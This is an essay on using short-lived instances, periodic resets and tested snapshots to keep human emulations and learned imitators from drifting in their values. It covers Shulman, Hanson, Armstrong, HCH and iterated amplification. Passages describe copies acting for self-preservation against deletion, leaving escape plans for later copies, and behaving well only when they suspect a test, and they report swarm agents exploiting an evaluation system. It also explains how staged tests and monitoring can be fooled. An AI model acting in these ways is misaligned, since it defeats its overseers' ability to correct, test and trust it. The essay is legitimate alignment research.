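# Short-lived instances and periodic resets as protection against drift in human imitations

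## What a short-lived imitation is and what drift it is meant to prevent

A human imitation is software that behaves as a particular person would. People who trust that person may also trust the software, at least at first, and give it work the person has no time for, such as decades of research or the supervision of other machines. But people change over a career, and an imitation that works for longer than any human life may end up with values that the original person would reject. This change is usually called drift. One proposed protection is to keep every run short. The operator can cap the software's working time, repeatedly restart it from a fixed saved state, or divide a long task among many copies that each work only briefly.

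### Two ways to copy a person

An emulation simulates a scanned brain in enough detail to reproduce its behaviour. A learned imitator is a model, today usually a language model, that learns to imitate a person from what they have written, said or done. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model can reproduce the diary's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely invent one, because a diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it has none.

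Nobody has yet emulated a human brain. The largest piece of one mapped down to the synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, measures about a cubic millimetre. When Zanichelli and colleagues wrote their report, researchers had fully checked 104 of the roughly 16,000 cells in that piece. Maximilian Schons, who co-wrote the report, guesses that the first human emulation will come in the late 2040s, give or take 20 to 50 years. djbinder, a user of the forum LessWrong, quotes this guess and broadly agrees with it in the 2026 essay *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*

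Rough versions of learned imitators already exist. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) describes one built from ten years of a research team member's private messages. The member's friends and colleagues chatted by text with two hidden partners and guessed which was the real person. They picked the member over the software in 13 of 20 rounds, and the software over a friend posing as the member in 7 of 10. With so few rounds, neither result can be distinguished from chance.

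Tests that compare imitators' answers with people's own have had mixed results. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that imitators built by Park and colleagues from interviews and surveys reproduced people's survey answers at 86% of the rate at which the people reproduced their own. Peng and colleagues, as summarised by Wellyanto and colleagues, ran 19 studies on imitators built from more than 500 answers per person and found only a weak correlation (0.20) with the same person's later answers. All of this evidence comes from short exchanges. A convincing ten-minute chat does not show that an imitation could do a month of sound legal drafting, and it cannot reveal drift.

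### A century in five weeks

Subjective time is time as the imitation experiences it, and it can pass much faster than clock time. In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), Hanson, an economist who has written on emulations since the 1990s, puts their typical speed at 1,000 times that of a human. The arithmetic is short:

100 years ÷ 1,000 = 0.1 years, or about 37 days.

At a thousand times human speed, three calendar years would hold 3,000 subjective ones. An emulation would finish an eight-hour working day in 29 seconds and age six weeks during its supervisor's one-hour lunch. On the podcast The Jim Rutt Show, Hanson gave a similar figure of roughly a subjective century per month, after which the emulation has to retire.

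The factor of 1,000 is a guess, and djbinder estimates a far lower maximum, about five times human speed. A detailed simulation has to update every neuron for each tenth of a millisecond of brain time, and the 20,000 or so chips that hold the brain must all finish one step before any can begin the next. At five times human speed, each step can take 20 microseconds, and the arithmetic for the neurons takes about 11 of them. At ten times human speed, each step can take only 10 microseconds, which is too short for the arithmetic alone. If that is right, a subjective century takes twenty calendar years, and three calendar years give a single emulation only fifteen subjective ones, which is still long enough for a person to change a good deal.

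The estimate assumes present-day chips and a fairly literal simulation of each cell, and either assumption could be wrong. It also doesn't apply to learned imitators, which have no neurons to update. "Subjective time" is less well defined for a language model, and the closest measure is how long the person would need to do the same work.

### What counts as drift

Suppose a new country wants a constitution, and a legal scholar known for fairness agrees to let it copy her. The operator saves a version of the copy, called the snapshot, and starts every run from it. Drift is a change in values, loyalties or conduct away from those of the snapshot. The snapshot itself may misrepresent the scholar. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes every imitator built from a person's answers as "by design a lossy representation". Limiting how long each run lasts cannot fix errors made in the copying,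 because each restart brings them back.

Drift may be gradual. Over thirty subjective years of arguing with the same ministers, the scholar's copy might come to favour a much stronger presidency than she ever did, without changing noticeably on any single day. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) describes this kind of drift, noting that copies may change their values as their experiences differ. Poor copying can also cause gradual drift if it affects how the copy learns. For example, djbinder expects that an emulation with slightly wrong rules for how synapses change would come to resemble the original after long exposure to a drug, recognisable but with altered emotions and personality. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the hypothetical example of a makeshift emulation that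 is just like a human over 30 seconds and then slowly diverges.

Change can also be sudden. A copy might read one very persuasive memorandum, or work out that the operator will delete it at five o'clock, and within minutes start drafting a clause to protect itself. A one-day cap does not prevent this and only limits how long the changed copy keeps working. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, thought a breakdown between gradual and sudden change was possible, in which emulations "might go crazy in some now unknown way" after a few hundred or a few thousand subjective years. How well a cap guards against that breakdown depends on whether age causes it.

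Fatigue differs from a change in values because a tired scholar makes mistakes in her cross-references but still wants the same constitution. Shulman treats tiredness, distraction and boredom as productivity problems, which the operator avoids by saving a worker in peak condition and starting a fresh copy for each short job. Restarting deals with both fatigue and changed values, so evidence about one is easily mistaken for evidence about the other. Language models show something similar to fatigue. Code with Andrea's blog post *Have you noticed that AI coding agents often perform worse* advises developers to start fresh sessions because coding agents grow less reliable late in a long one. Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, ran hundreds of agents on one body of code for weeks and still needs "periodic fresh starts to combat drift and tunnel vision". Drift here seems to mean losing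 track of the task, so the fact that fresh starts help with it does not show that they preserve anyone's loyalties.

### Three designs for one constitution

An instance is one running copy started from the snapshot, and an episode is the stretch of work it does before the operator ends it.

The simplest design is a capped run. The operator starts a rested and briefed instance of the scholar, gives it a subjective week to write a draft, collects the draft and deletes the instance. If the work requires knowledge the scholar lacks, such as the country's case law, Shulman's procedure is to have one instance study it, save a new snapshot when that instance has finished, and use short runs from the new snapshot to write the separate chapters. But any change the weeks of study made to the scholar's outlook will be present in every copy started from that snapshot.

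A series of instances can do a longer job. Each works for an hour and writes down its progress, and then the operator carries out a reset, ending that instance and starting a fresh one from the same snapshot. The new instance has never seen the draft, so it begins by reading the record, which is whatever earlier instances have left for later ones, such as notes, half-finished articles and a list of points that the ministers have conceded. This reading is the episode's start-up time. If it takes fifteen minutes of each hour, forty hours of episodes yield thirty hours of new drafting. Programmers already run language models in much this way. Osmani's *Long-running Agents* describes a loop in which the agent remembers nothing from earlier rounds and starts each one by reading a plan, a progress file and a rulebook from disk.

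In a tree, the instances divide the question among themselves instead of taking turns at it. One copy of the scholar receives the whole commission and sends out sub-questions, such as how the state should appoint its judges. The copy that receives this sub-question asks others how federations elsewhere appoint their judges, and what happened where a parliament refused to confirm anybody. Each copy combines the answers it gets and passes the result back up. If every instance above the bottom row asks five sub-questions and the tree has four levels, it contains 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 = 156 instances. Each works for only an hour, but together they do 156 hours of work, about a month at a normal working week. If the sub-questions go out in parallel and instances pause while they wait for answers, the job takes about four subjective hours, or 14 seconds of clock time at Hanson's speed. The idealised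 version, an infinitely deep tree in which answers arrive instantly, is called HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH".

### What a reset puts back

Resetting an emulation restores a saved brain state, which consists of the connections between neurons, the strength of each synapse, and the activity under way when the state was saved. Hanson assumed in 1994 that emulated brains would come with extra wiring to make these states easy to read and write. The synapse data alone would take up three to five petabytes by djbinder's estimate, enough to fill several thousand one-terabyte hard drives.

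Freezing an emulation's synapses would be a more direct way to prevent drift, but a frozen emulation cannot form new memories, and djbinder expects it to behave plausibly for seconds or minutes at most. An emulation that can do a day's work therefore needs synapses that can change, so it can drift during that day.

A language model starts with its weights, the numbers set by training, and an opening prompt that tells it whom to imitate. In ordinary use, the weights stay fixed during a session, and only the context window changes, which is the text the model can take into account at once. A new session empties that window, so a reset is just a new session with the same weights and opening prompt. If the operator trains the model further on its own output, however, the weights change, and a proper reset must also restore them. The imitator that Wellyanto and colleagues built looks up passages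 in an archive of messages while it chats. If the operator added the imitator's own conversations to such an archive, a new session would no longer restore the original starting point.

### Four choices in every design

All three designs leave the same four decisions to the operator.

The most obvious variable is episode length, which limits both how much an instance can change and how much it can learn. Another is what the record contains. The scholar's copies might pass on only the text of the articles, or their reasons as well, or frank advice on which minister to distrust. A third is the number of instances, which may be one at a time, 156, or the billions that Shulman imagines staffing a bureaucracy.

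The fourth choice, when to replace the snapshot, is easy to overlook. If the operator never replaces it, the scholar's copies will go on drafting for the country as it stood on the day of the scan. A snapshot from an instance that has kept up with events also preserves the effects of everything else that has happened to that instance. A new scan or new training data from the living scholar avoids this, but she ages at the ordinary rate and may have changed her mind. This choice can also undo the others. If an operator ends every episode after an hour but saves a new snapshot at the end of each one, the result is one long run with pauses, and the hourly resets limit nothing.

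### Where the idea comes from

The idea began in writing about brain emulation. Hanson suggested in 1994 that investors might train only backups saved below some critical subjective age, in case older minds broke down. His later book *The Age of Em* describes an economy in which most emulations are temporary copies that end after a short task. In 2010 Shulman proposed deleting emulations after a limited time to prevent their values from changing. A year later Stuart Armstrong described uploading a very able scientist of good character and running the upload at very high speed. The upload would return to its starting state every subjective hour and could pass only a virtual library to the next instance. In January 2016 Paul Christiano described HCH as a way to define a person's considered judgement precisely.

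## The case for restarting from a tested snapshot

An operator who holds a snapshot of a mind can test that same mind in thousands of situations and then send an untouched copy to work. An employer judging a human candidate's character lacks this advantage, because the employer can watch her only in the situations that happen to arise, and she changes in the meantime. Shulman based his 2010 argument for resets on this advantage.

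### From a saved state to a trusted workforce

Shulman starts from the claim that all copies of a saved emulation begin with the same motives and loyalties. Whatever the operator learns about one copy therefore applies to the others, at least at first.

The next step is testing, for which Shulman lists psychological tests, staged situations and direct observation of the running software. In the constitution example, the operator might start forty copies of the legal scholar, have a minister offer each one a bribe, varying the sum and the excuse, and then delete all forty. The copy that goes to work the next day starts from the original snapshot, so it has never met the minister and cannot have learned what the testers were looking for.

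The test results go out of date once a working copy has experiences of its own. In Shulman's last step, the operator deletes each working copy after a limited time, before its values have diverged, and replaces it with a fresh one from the same state. The operator then always employs a mind close to the one that passed the tests. Shulman concludes that any number of copies with "stable identical motivations" could work together even without laws. The copies have to accept deletion. Shulman also acknowledges that a dictatorship could use the technique as easily as a democracy.

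A 2016 post at Econlib applies the same reasoning to ability, for a cruel purpose. An employer could create a few dozen copies of a worker, give them life-or-death incentives, see how much they achieve, and threaten all the other copies with pain if they achieve less.

### Rested workers and forgetful inspectors

Shulman also expects resets to raise output, because every job can start from the saved state in which the emulation was working best. *The Age of Em* estimates that emulations could afford an archive copy at least every five subjective minutes, which gives at least 96 candidates from an eight-hour day. For tasks under about an hour, Shulman thinks the method might multiply productivity severalfold. But the most productive state may not be the most trustworthy, so the operator has to test the state that will do the work.

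Resets can also protect secrets. Suppose two countries that distrust each other agree to ban a dangerous technology. Neither wants foreign inspectors in its laboratories, because they would learn things useful in a war. Shulman proposes using joint teams of emulations from both countries as inspectors, running inside a program whose code everyone can read. The inspectors may send only short, public messages, which leaves little room for hidden codes, and each can raise the alarm independently. Regularly resetting the teams to their saved states erases their memories of the laboratories.

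*The Age of Em* describes similar uses for short-lived copies. Police copies could search private files and report only violations of the law. Two negotiators could each put a copy into a sealed "safe" that outputs only a yes or a no. One could then show the other "you'd agree with me if I could tell you what I know" without revealing it. The purpose in all these cases is forgetting, so even an inspector whose values never drifted would need the reset.

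### A scientist who starts again every hour

In Armstrong's 2011 toy model, a scientist restarts every subjective hour with only a virtual library to work from. Armstrong wanted someone with Einstein's ability and Gandhi's character, whose mission would be to take over the world for everyone's good.

Armstrong thought this avoided a common problem besides drift. Artificial intelligence built from scratch may misunderstand what people want, whereas an upload starts with a human understanding of it.

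The library lets a reset upload use earlier work without remembering it. One reader asked why the operator would reset the upload at all if its old memories could be written directly into the new one. The operator probably wants to keep the results of the work but discard the effects of having done it. A book can record a proof without passing on the frustration of the forty hours spent on it, though a book can also change its reader's values.

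### Hanson's spurs

Hanson's "spurs" are much like Armstrong's hourly scientist but exist for economic reasons. A spur is a copy that an emulation makes at the start of a working day, and it ends or retires by the close of that day. Hanson told MIT IDE that spurs would last only a few hours, and *The Age of Em* puts many of their tasks at about one subjective hour. Spurs cut costs by a factor of two or three but lose whatever the copy would have learned from the task. A 2016 review of the book on the blog Computational Complexity describes a copy that does a menial job, perhaps for only a few minutes, and then gets a long retirement at a slow, low-power speed.

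This arrangement prevents much less drift than Shulman's because it in effect replaces the snapshot every day. The emulation that makes the spurs keeps living and working for perhaps a subjective century, so the spurs it makes in year sixty start from a mind sixty years older than the one the first spurs started from.

Hanson's estimate helps the case for resets in one respect. If short runs are cheaper anyway, an operator who keeps them short for safety won't necessarily lose business to one who doesn't.

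### How much drift an hourly reset removes

Nobody has measured drift in an emulation, so these figures are only illustrative. A job of 100,000 working hours, about fifty years at 2,000 hours a year, could be done in one uninterrupted run or in a series of one-hour episodes.

Suppose first that drift is a random walk, in which each hour moves the copy's values by a small step in a random direction. Many of the steps cancel, so the typical distance from the snapshot grows with the square root of the number of hours:

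√100,000 ≈ 316 steps.

A copy that restarts every hour gets only about one step away. Resets therefore cut the accumulated drift about 316-fold.

If drift is a steady trend, every step goes in the same direction. The scholar's copy might favor a strong presidency very slightly more with each hour of argument. Without resets, it would be 100,000 steps from its starting point after 100,000 hours. Hourly resets would keep it within one step, cutting the drift 100,000-fold.

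Longer episodes give up part of this protection:

| Episode length | Reduction if drift is a random walk | Reduction if drift is a steady trend |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 316-fold | 100,000-fold |
| 8 hours | 112-fold | 12,500-fold |
| 40 hours | 50-fold | 2,500-fold |

A steady trend is worse than its figures suggest. If the drift is a random walk, the instances finish their hours biased in different directions, and their errors partly cancel when the operator combines their work. With a steady trend, all 100,000 instances drift slightly the same way, so every article of the constitution may favour the president a little.

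Both calculations also assume that the first hour changes a copy no more than any later hour does. That may be wrong, because the first hour is when the copy learns what it is and what its job will be. If the copy moves two-thirds of the way to a new outlook in that hour and the rest of the way by the end of the week, hourly resets reduce the drift by only a third. The calculations also assume that no drift passes from one instance to the next through the library.

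### Rare, sudden changes

Sudden changes, which a reset cuts short but does not prevent, need a separate calculation. Suppose that in each one-hour episode there is a one-in-a-million chance that something turns the instance against its operator. The chance of at least one such change in 100,000 episodes is:

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^100,000 ≈ 9.5%.

An uninterrupted run with the same risk per hour has the same 9.5% chance of a change, but the changed copy then keeps running for roughly 50,000 hours on average, compared with half an hour under hourly resets.

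An instance can still do harm in half an hour. At a thousand times human speed, that half hour takes less than two seconds of clock time, so no human supervisor could step in. The operator is fairly safe if the instance can only write a draft that somebody reads later, but much less safe if it can transfer money or send orders.

### How anyone could know that an hour is short enough

One of Armstrong's readers asked how anybody could know that an hour was short enough to prevent drift. Another accused the questioner of the "fallacy of gray". *The Fallacy of Gray*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences, describes this as the mistake of noticing that nothing is purely black or white and concluding that all grays are the same. Its example is a person who hears that the odds against something are astronomical and replies that there is still a chance. The second reader argued that certainty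 may be impossible, but an hour offers less opportunity for moral drift than a thousand years.

The questioner conceded the point and said they had misread "hour" as an hour of clock time, which at Hanson's speed is about six subjective weeks.

The concession was too quick, because an hour can be safer than a thousand years and still not be safe enough for a mind whose mission is to take over the world. A third reader gave a better answer, estimating from ordinary experience that people with stable, thoughtful personalities, in stable surroundings and with moderate stimulation, seldom change their values much in an hour. But Armstrong's scientist would wake as software, alone, with enormous power and an hour to use it, so experience with people in stable surroundings is weak evidence about that hour. Someone else guessed that even a subjective week would be fine, but offered no more evidence.

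### What the tests can establish

Each reset also restores any fault in the snapshot, such as a contempt the scholar has always hidden for some minority. Shulman relies on testing to find such faults, and that takes more testing than it may seem.

A snapshot that betrays its operator about once in 33,000 episodes has a 5% chance of getting through 100,000 test episodes without a betrayal. Over a job of the same length, it would be 95% likely to betray the operator at least once. Ruling out a betrayal rate of one in a million with 95% confidence takes about three million test episodes with no betrayal.

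Writing three million realistic one-hour tests that differ from one another is much harder than running them, so computing power may not be the main obstacle. A thousand copies running in parallel would finish the tests in three hours of clock time at Hanson's speed, or in 25 days at djbinder's five times human speed. If the simulation contains no randomness, a copy that meets the same staged scene twice will do exactly the same thing, and the operator learns nothing from the repeat.

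Short episodes make one part of testing easier, because a test can last as long as the instance will run. Conduct over days can be hard to foresee from a brief trial. Fortune (2026) reports on simulated worlds in which AI agents ran for several days. The world whose agents were based on the language model Grok ended in extinction within four days, after 183 crimes. The simulation's creators concluded that over long periods agents "begin exploring the boundaries of their environments". An instance that runs for an hour never operates for that long, but its job continues after it ends. The scholar who starts in hour 80,000 will find ministers, quarrels and half-finished articles that nobody could have staged in a test before the work began.

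Staged tests have another weakness if the copy suspects that it is in one. In *The Age of Em*, emulations agree to occasionally enter simulations that they cannot tell from reality. They therefore suspect a test whenever something unusual happens, and Hanson expects this to make them especially loyal then. This helps an operator who wants good conduct on the job, but it makes the snapshot's motives harder to measure. A copy that refuses a strange bribe may only be cautious, and it could behave differently once it has good reason to think a situation is real.

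Hanson doubts that a mind has a neat set of motives to measure. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, he suggests that Shulman pictures a mind's values as something like a small file, which the operator can keep fixed while the rest of the mind works. Hanson thinks values in a large mind may not separate so easily from its other parts. If he is right, the operator will not find a list of loyalties by inspecting the software. The tests can only sample what the copy does in particular situations, and the operator has to guess how it will behave in others.

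He also expects that making a mind even more loyal would probably weaken other traits, such as mental agility, because evolution and culture have long shaped people to fit into loyal teams. Operators facing competition could then be tempted to choose a sharper snapshot over a more reliable one. Shulman himself warns that firms under pressure may adopt changes to the emulation software that raise output but also the risk of insanity or altered values. Earlier test results are weak evidence of how a snapshot will behave after such a change, so it has to be tested again.

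### Waking to a one-hour life

An instance that knows it will end in an hour may behave differently from the person the operator scanned. It might rush, stop caring about its reputation, or try to survive. Another of Armstrong's readers worried that even a Gandhi could come to resent the arrangement and leave later copies a plan for escaping it.

One reply was to choose a person who is willing to be reset and will stay willing for at least an hour. The willingness doesn't have to last across resets, because each new instance starts with the volunteer's original willingness. *The Age of Em* similarly predicts that emulations will be comfortable with ending a short-lived copy and will think of it as a part of themselves that they choose not to remember. Both views are predictions about minds that do not yet exist.

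The volunteer can supply some evidence before the scan. The first instance will wake in the same state of mind, so a person who dreads the prospect has good reason to expect a frightened copy. This evidence is more useful for predicting the first minute of the episode than the last ten. One reader who would have volunteered wanted some shorter trial runs first and a good mood when the operator saved the main snapshot. That is sensible, since every later instance would wake in the same mood.

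Full-length tests can cover the rest, as long as the test copies believe that they have only an hour and that their work is real. The test conditions are wrong if an operator promises the test copies a long retirement but then employs copies for an hour before deleting them.

### When every copy fails at once

Testing a few copies gives information about the rest because all the copies are alike, but this also means they share the same weaknesses. Suppose a minister writes a memorandum that wrongly persuades the scholar that emergency powers need no time limit. A scholar who works without resets might accept the argument, notice the mistake a month later and be more careful with that minister. With hourly resets, each new instance that reads the memorandum accepts the argument, and has no record that an earlier copy was fooled unless someone has put a warning in the library.

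Asking several copies to vote does not help much. If three advisers each have an independent 1% chance of misjudging a clause, the chance that at least two of them get it wrong is about 3 in 10,000. If the three are copies of one snapshot, and any memorandum that misleads one misleads them all, the chance stays at 1%. The vote will also be unanimous, which may make the operator more confident in the wrong answer.

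An attacker could exploit this. In *The Age of Em*, most emulations fear "mind-theft", in which someone steals a copy and runs it without permission. A thief with the scholar's snapshot could use the operator's own testing method, trying thousands of memorandums on stolen copies and resetting them after each failure, then send the one that worked to the real instances.

Copies started from the same snapshot can fail in different ways, because their experiences differ once they start work. Even agents in a single swarm can respond differently to misconduct. *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026) describes a swarm of DeepMind agents that worked on mathematical problems and could communicate through a bulletin board, private messages and a shared library of successful solutions. One agent found a way to exploit the evaluation system and cheating emerged, but whistleblowers among the agents later challenged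 it. No outsider had prompted either side. The agents also had a private channel for reporting bugs and grievances, but nobody was actively monitoring it. Such dissent protects the operator only if someone reads the complaints, and it is less likely when every instance starts from the same snapshot and reads the same misleading page.

Shared failures are at least easy to reproduce. Once the operator suspects the memorandum, they can have a fresh copy read it under observation and keep it away from later instances. Another defence is to use snapshots of several different people. Armstrong's readers suggested a small community of scholars because they thought a lone researcher would lack other perspectives. Such a group would also force an attacker to fool several people instead of one. How much this helps depends on how different they are, since three constitutional lawyers who trained under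 the same professor may well fall for the same memorandum.

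## The case for building long thought out of many short episodes

A reset keeps a copy close to the mind that passed the tests, but a copy that works for an hour can do only an hour's thinking, and many questions take longer. HCH gets around this limit by letting each copy put parts of its question to other copies. Paul Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018, a repost of the 2016 essay) explains it with a man named Hugh who owns a question-answering machine. The machine answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. When Hugh consults it, he is in effect consulting a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on.

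Rafael Harth pointed out in a comment on the essay that HCH is a family of schemes, which he indexed by the person, h, and the time each copy has to think, t. For an operator, h is the snapshot and t is the episode length. Harth thought it unclear whether any person exists whose one-hour copies would together give superintelligent answers.

Another commenter asked how the chain of copies ends. If Hugh always hands his question on unchanged, every copy does the same and nobody does any work. The reply was that Hugh should answer whatever he can and split up only what he can't, so that the questions get smaller at each step. Christiano accepts that if they don't get smaller, the definition no longer fixes a single answer and may permit bad ones.

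### Seventeen scholars and one clause

Suppose the ministers ask the copy of the legal scholar how long an emergency decree should last. The operator allows a three-level tree of copies and gives each copy one hour.

The copy at the top picks four sub-questions and sends each to a fresh copy. The sub-questions are how long such decrees last in comparable countries, which emergencies go on longest, how quickly this parliament could meet in a crisis, and how a president might abuse whatever limit the constitution sets.

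The copy that receives the question about abuse asks three more copies whether a president could declare a second emergency after the first expires, stop parliament from meeting, or ignore a court that strikes down the decree. These three are at the bottom of the tree and answer from what the scholar already knows. One replies that a second declaration is easy unless the text forbids a new decree on the same facts. The copy that asked them combines their replies into a paragraph, warning that a short limit is useless without a rule against repeats. The top copy reads four such paragraphs and writes the clause: the decree lapses after thirty days unless parliament votes to renew it, and the president may not issue another on the same facts.

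If the other three second-level copies also ask three questions each, the tree contains 1 + 4 + 12 = 17 copies. They do 17 hours of work, and none of them is more than an hour older than the snapshot. If the sub-questions go out in parallel and copies pause while they wait, the job takes three subjective hours. But the top copy may want to see one answer before it chooses its next question. If every copy asks its questions one at a time, the job takes 17 hours, so an operator has to choose between speed and better-chosen questions.

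Living people are harder to pause than emulations, whose operator can stop the software without losing anything. *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, from Ought, a research organisation that studied how to divide up reasoning, considers workers who each have 15 minutes. A worker who waits for an answer keeps thinking, which breaks the time limit, so Ought preferred to give the waiting task to a new worker, who sees the previous worker's notes but not their thoughts. To keep the tree of sub-questions finite, Ought gives the top worker a fixed budget of calls, and each worker decides how much of it a sub-question may use.

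### Letting the copies talk to each other

In the plain tree, a copy answers one question and ends. If the top copy doesn't understand the warning about repeated decrees, it has to start another copy and explain everything again. In *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, Alex Zhu calls this version weak HCH. In strong HCH, the copies can also message each other directly and read and write a shared memory. Zhu notes that most people who write "HCH" mean the weak version, but Christiano came to mean the strong one.

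In a messaging scheme Ought describes, each message to a copy produces a new saved version of that copy, and others can write to any saved version as often as they like. Messages can also contain pointers, labels that each stand for a document. A copy can read the document or just pass the label on. Without pointers, the scheme could not even sort a list of a million items, because nobody could read the list in 15 minutes.

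Ought could only approximate these saved versions by giving different people the same notes, because nobody can save a person's state of mind and return to it. An operator can do this with an emulation, so strong HCH suits emulations better than the human workers Ought was designing for.

Shared memory also helps with tasks that need a lot of accumulated knowledge. Zhu asks how copies of someone who knows no calculus could design a rocket, and suggests that the memory would hold the knowledge while the copies worked on it like ants in a colony. Zhu admits to being confused about the details.

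These additions weaken the protection against drift. A copy that spends an hour on each of forty messages has lived for forty hours, so the operator has to limit its total age as well as the length of each reply. One copy's changed views can also reach all the others through the shared memory.

### Can many short thinkers replace one long one?

Zhu says HCH aims to find out what a person would think after an arbitrarily long time. A copy of the person could make some progress on a question and pass its work to another copy to continue, so a chain of short episodes could imitate one person thinking for a long time. Many such chains could imitate a team, and teams of teams could imitate a company. Zhu concludes that even weak HCH could do the mental work of an economy the size of the United States economy.

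One argument for this hope is that a lone thinker also works by sub-questions. Someone who multiplies 23 by 14 in their head will probably work out 23 × 10 and 23 × 4, then add 230 and 92. A scholar who spends a year on a constitution also breaks the job into questions, then breaks up the ones that are still too hard. The scholar and the tree both divide the problem. They differ in that the scholar remembers how she reached each answer, whereas a copy in the tree gets a few written paragraphs.

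Zhu also offers a calculation of what patience might achieve. Suppose that a person with an IQ of 180 who knew only arithmetic could prove Fermat's Last Theorem in 2,000 years, and that someone 20 points lower always needs 100 years to make one year's progress. For a person with an IQ of 120, the proof would then take:

2,000 × 100 × 100 × 100 = 2 billion years.

A tree can easily supply this much time. If every copy works for a day and asks ten questions, thirteen levels provide about three billion years of thinking. But the factor of 100 is a guess, and the calculation assumes that more time can always make up for less ability. No number of years is enough if the proof needs even one idea that the less able person would never have.

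A commenter asked Christiano for the hardest problem that such a tree could solve with only ten levels. It would contain 1,111,111,111 copies and do about three million years of thinking. Christiano guessed that it could go from no calculus to general relativity if the copies could use pointers, though most people were less optimistic. The commenter replied that one day isn't enough even to become fluent in calculus. No experiment supports Christiano's guess, and to address the commenter's objection, an experiment would have to test whether a group can use knowledge that none of its members has time to learn.

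In a later discussion, a critic asked where people had got the idea that HCH would be as good as a person thinking for a long time, and saw no reason to expect it to come close. A defender gave the example of someone choosing where to buy a house. With unlimited time, the buyer would visit every neighbourhood in every city and compare their safety, prices and other features. With many copies, the buyer could send one to check each feature of each neighbourhood and have others combine the reports. The critic observed that this assumes the problem can be divided, and the defender agreed.

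Another defender gave up the literal comparison and kept the weaker claim that a large team of copies of a non-expert could do as well as one expert. It is easier to defend and is enough for an operator who wants a good constitution and doesn't mind how the copies arrive at it.

The comparison with a long-lived thinker is also valid only if the thinker stays trustworthy. Someone who had thought for 10,000 years might have drifted a long way, so their conclusions would be a poor standard for judging the tree. The operator wants the knowledge such a person would have gained, combined with the values they started with.

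### Training a model to replace the tree

A billion copies would be expensive to run. Iterated amplification, Christiano's proposed method for approximating HCH, trains a model to give the kind of answer that a tree would give. *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, a critique of the method, writes the central step as:

A[n+1] = Distil(Amplify(H, A[n]))

Here H is the human and A[n] is the current model. In the amplification step, the human works with help from many copies of the model. In the distillation step, the operator trains a new, faster model to do what this team does.

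In the simplest version, A[0] imitates the scholar answering questions alone. The living scholar then takes harder questions, splits them into sub-questions for copies of A[0], and writes answers based on their replies. A[1] learns to go straight from the questions to her answers, so a single run of A[1] does roughly the work of a two-level tree. Next she works with copies of A[1], and the model trained on those answers, A[2], does roughly the work of three levels. If she continues this way, A[9] does roughly the work of ten.

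Short episodes suit this training because they are quick to demonstrate. In a working year of 2,000 hours, the scholar can provide 2,000 one-hour examples but only about a dozen month-long ones. Short episodes are also close to behaviour that people have observed. Many lawyers have spent an hour on a constitutional question, but nobody has spent 3,000 years on one, so a model imitating that would have to extrapolate.

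Training can also cause drift. If each round preserved 99% of whatever made the scholar trustworthy, only 37% would remain after 100 rounds, even if no episode lasted more than an hour. Zhu's FAQ raises this worry about repeated imitation and answers that imitation mainly serves to get each new model started. Most of the assurance is supposed to come from rewarding the model for actions and explanations that its overseers approve of. The human and many copies of the old model audit the new one at random, which they can do because the new model is meant to be weaker than the whole team.

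Zhu also warns that the trained model doesn't work like a tree internally. It may reach its answers in ways the scholar never would. Limiting t keeps the demonstrations close to her ordinary behavior but doesn't ensure that the model has learned to reason as she does.

### A person with amnesia and good notes

In another scheme for learned imitators, no operator resets the imitation, but it forgets anyway. Michael Cohen, in *Just Imitate Humans?* (2019), imagines a household of people who take turns at a computer while software learns to predict what they will do. At every step, the software estimates how much it would learn by watching them choose the next action. If that exceeds a set threshold, the people choose. Otherwise, the software draws an action from its own predictions. Cohen named the scheme HSIFAUH, for "Humans Stepping In For An Uncertain HSIFAUH".

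The threshold limits how badly the software can imitate the household. Cohen measures the error by KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. If ε is the threshold and w is the share of its belief that the software gives to the correct model of the people, then whenever the software acts:

KL divergence < ε / w

With ε = 0.001 and w = 0.1, the divergence is below 0.01, and the software's probability for any action is within about seven percentage points of the true one. But nobody can observe w, and it starts out very small. If w is one in a million, the same threshold gives no useful guarantee.

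The forgetting happens because the software works much faster than the household. The people who step in have not lived through most of its work, and because it updates its beliefs only when they act, it learns to predict somebody who hasn't either. A critic compared this to a person who has amnesia between steps but can read notes, and Cohen agreed. Cohen also withdrew a suggestion that the imitations could learn new skills from a textbook. He still expected them to manage tasks such as writing code, even if the people had time to review only the last hundred or so steps.

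This resembles a series of hourly resets with a shared record, except that the operator can't directly set the amount of forgetting, which depends on how often the people step in and how much they read when they do. Cohen still saw advantages over HCH. Copies of the imitation could organise themselves like a firm, with managers who move work around, while HCH has a fixed tree. The software also requests human examples where it most needs them. In HCH, the human may demonstrate only the job at the top of the tree, so the copies lower down get no further training in their own jobs.

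*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) proves a guarantee for a related design. Unlike earlier guarantees, which covered only settings that start over, as a game does, it holds even if the world and the demonstrator never start over, including during training. The imitator deliberately underestimates the probability of every action. If its estimates add up to 90%, it asks the demonstrator what to do the other 10% of the time. These requests soon become rare. The proof puts an upper limit on how likely the imitator is to cause any event that would have been unlikely with the demonstrator in charge throughout.

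The guarantee is relative to what the demonstrator would have done, so it protects against copying errors but not against changes in the person. If the scholar herself would have come to favour an all-powerful president after a century of drafting, an imitator that does the same satisfies the guarantee.

### A day to answer or to ask for another day

The question-answer counterfactual interval (QACI) gives a simulated researcher a fixed time to answer a question or request more intervals. Tamsin Leake and Julia Persson set out its mathematics for the organisation Orthogonal in *formalizing the qaci alignment formal goal*.

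A researcher receives a large file of random data, thinks for a day, and sends back a file of her own. An AI system starts only after that. The random file is long enough to be unique, so the system can use it to pick out that researcher and that day in its model of the world. The system then works out what she would have sent back if the file had contained something else, such as a request to describe the goal the system should pursue. Because the real day is already over, the system can't influence what happened in it.

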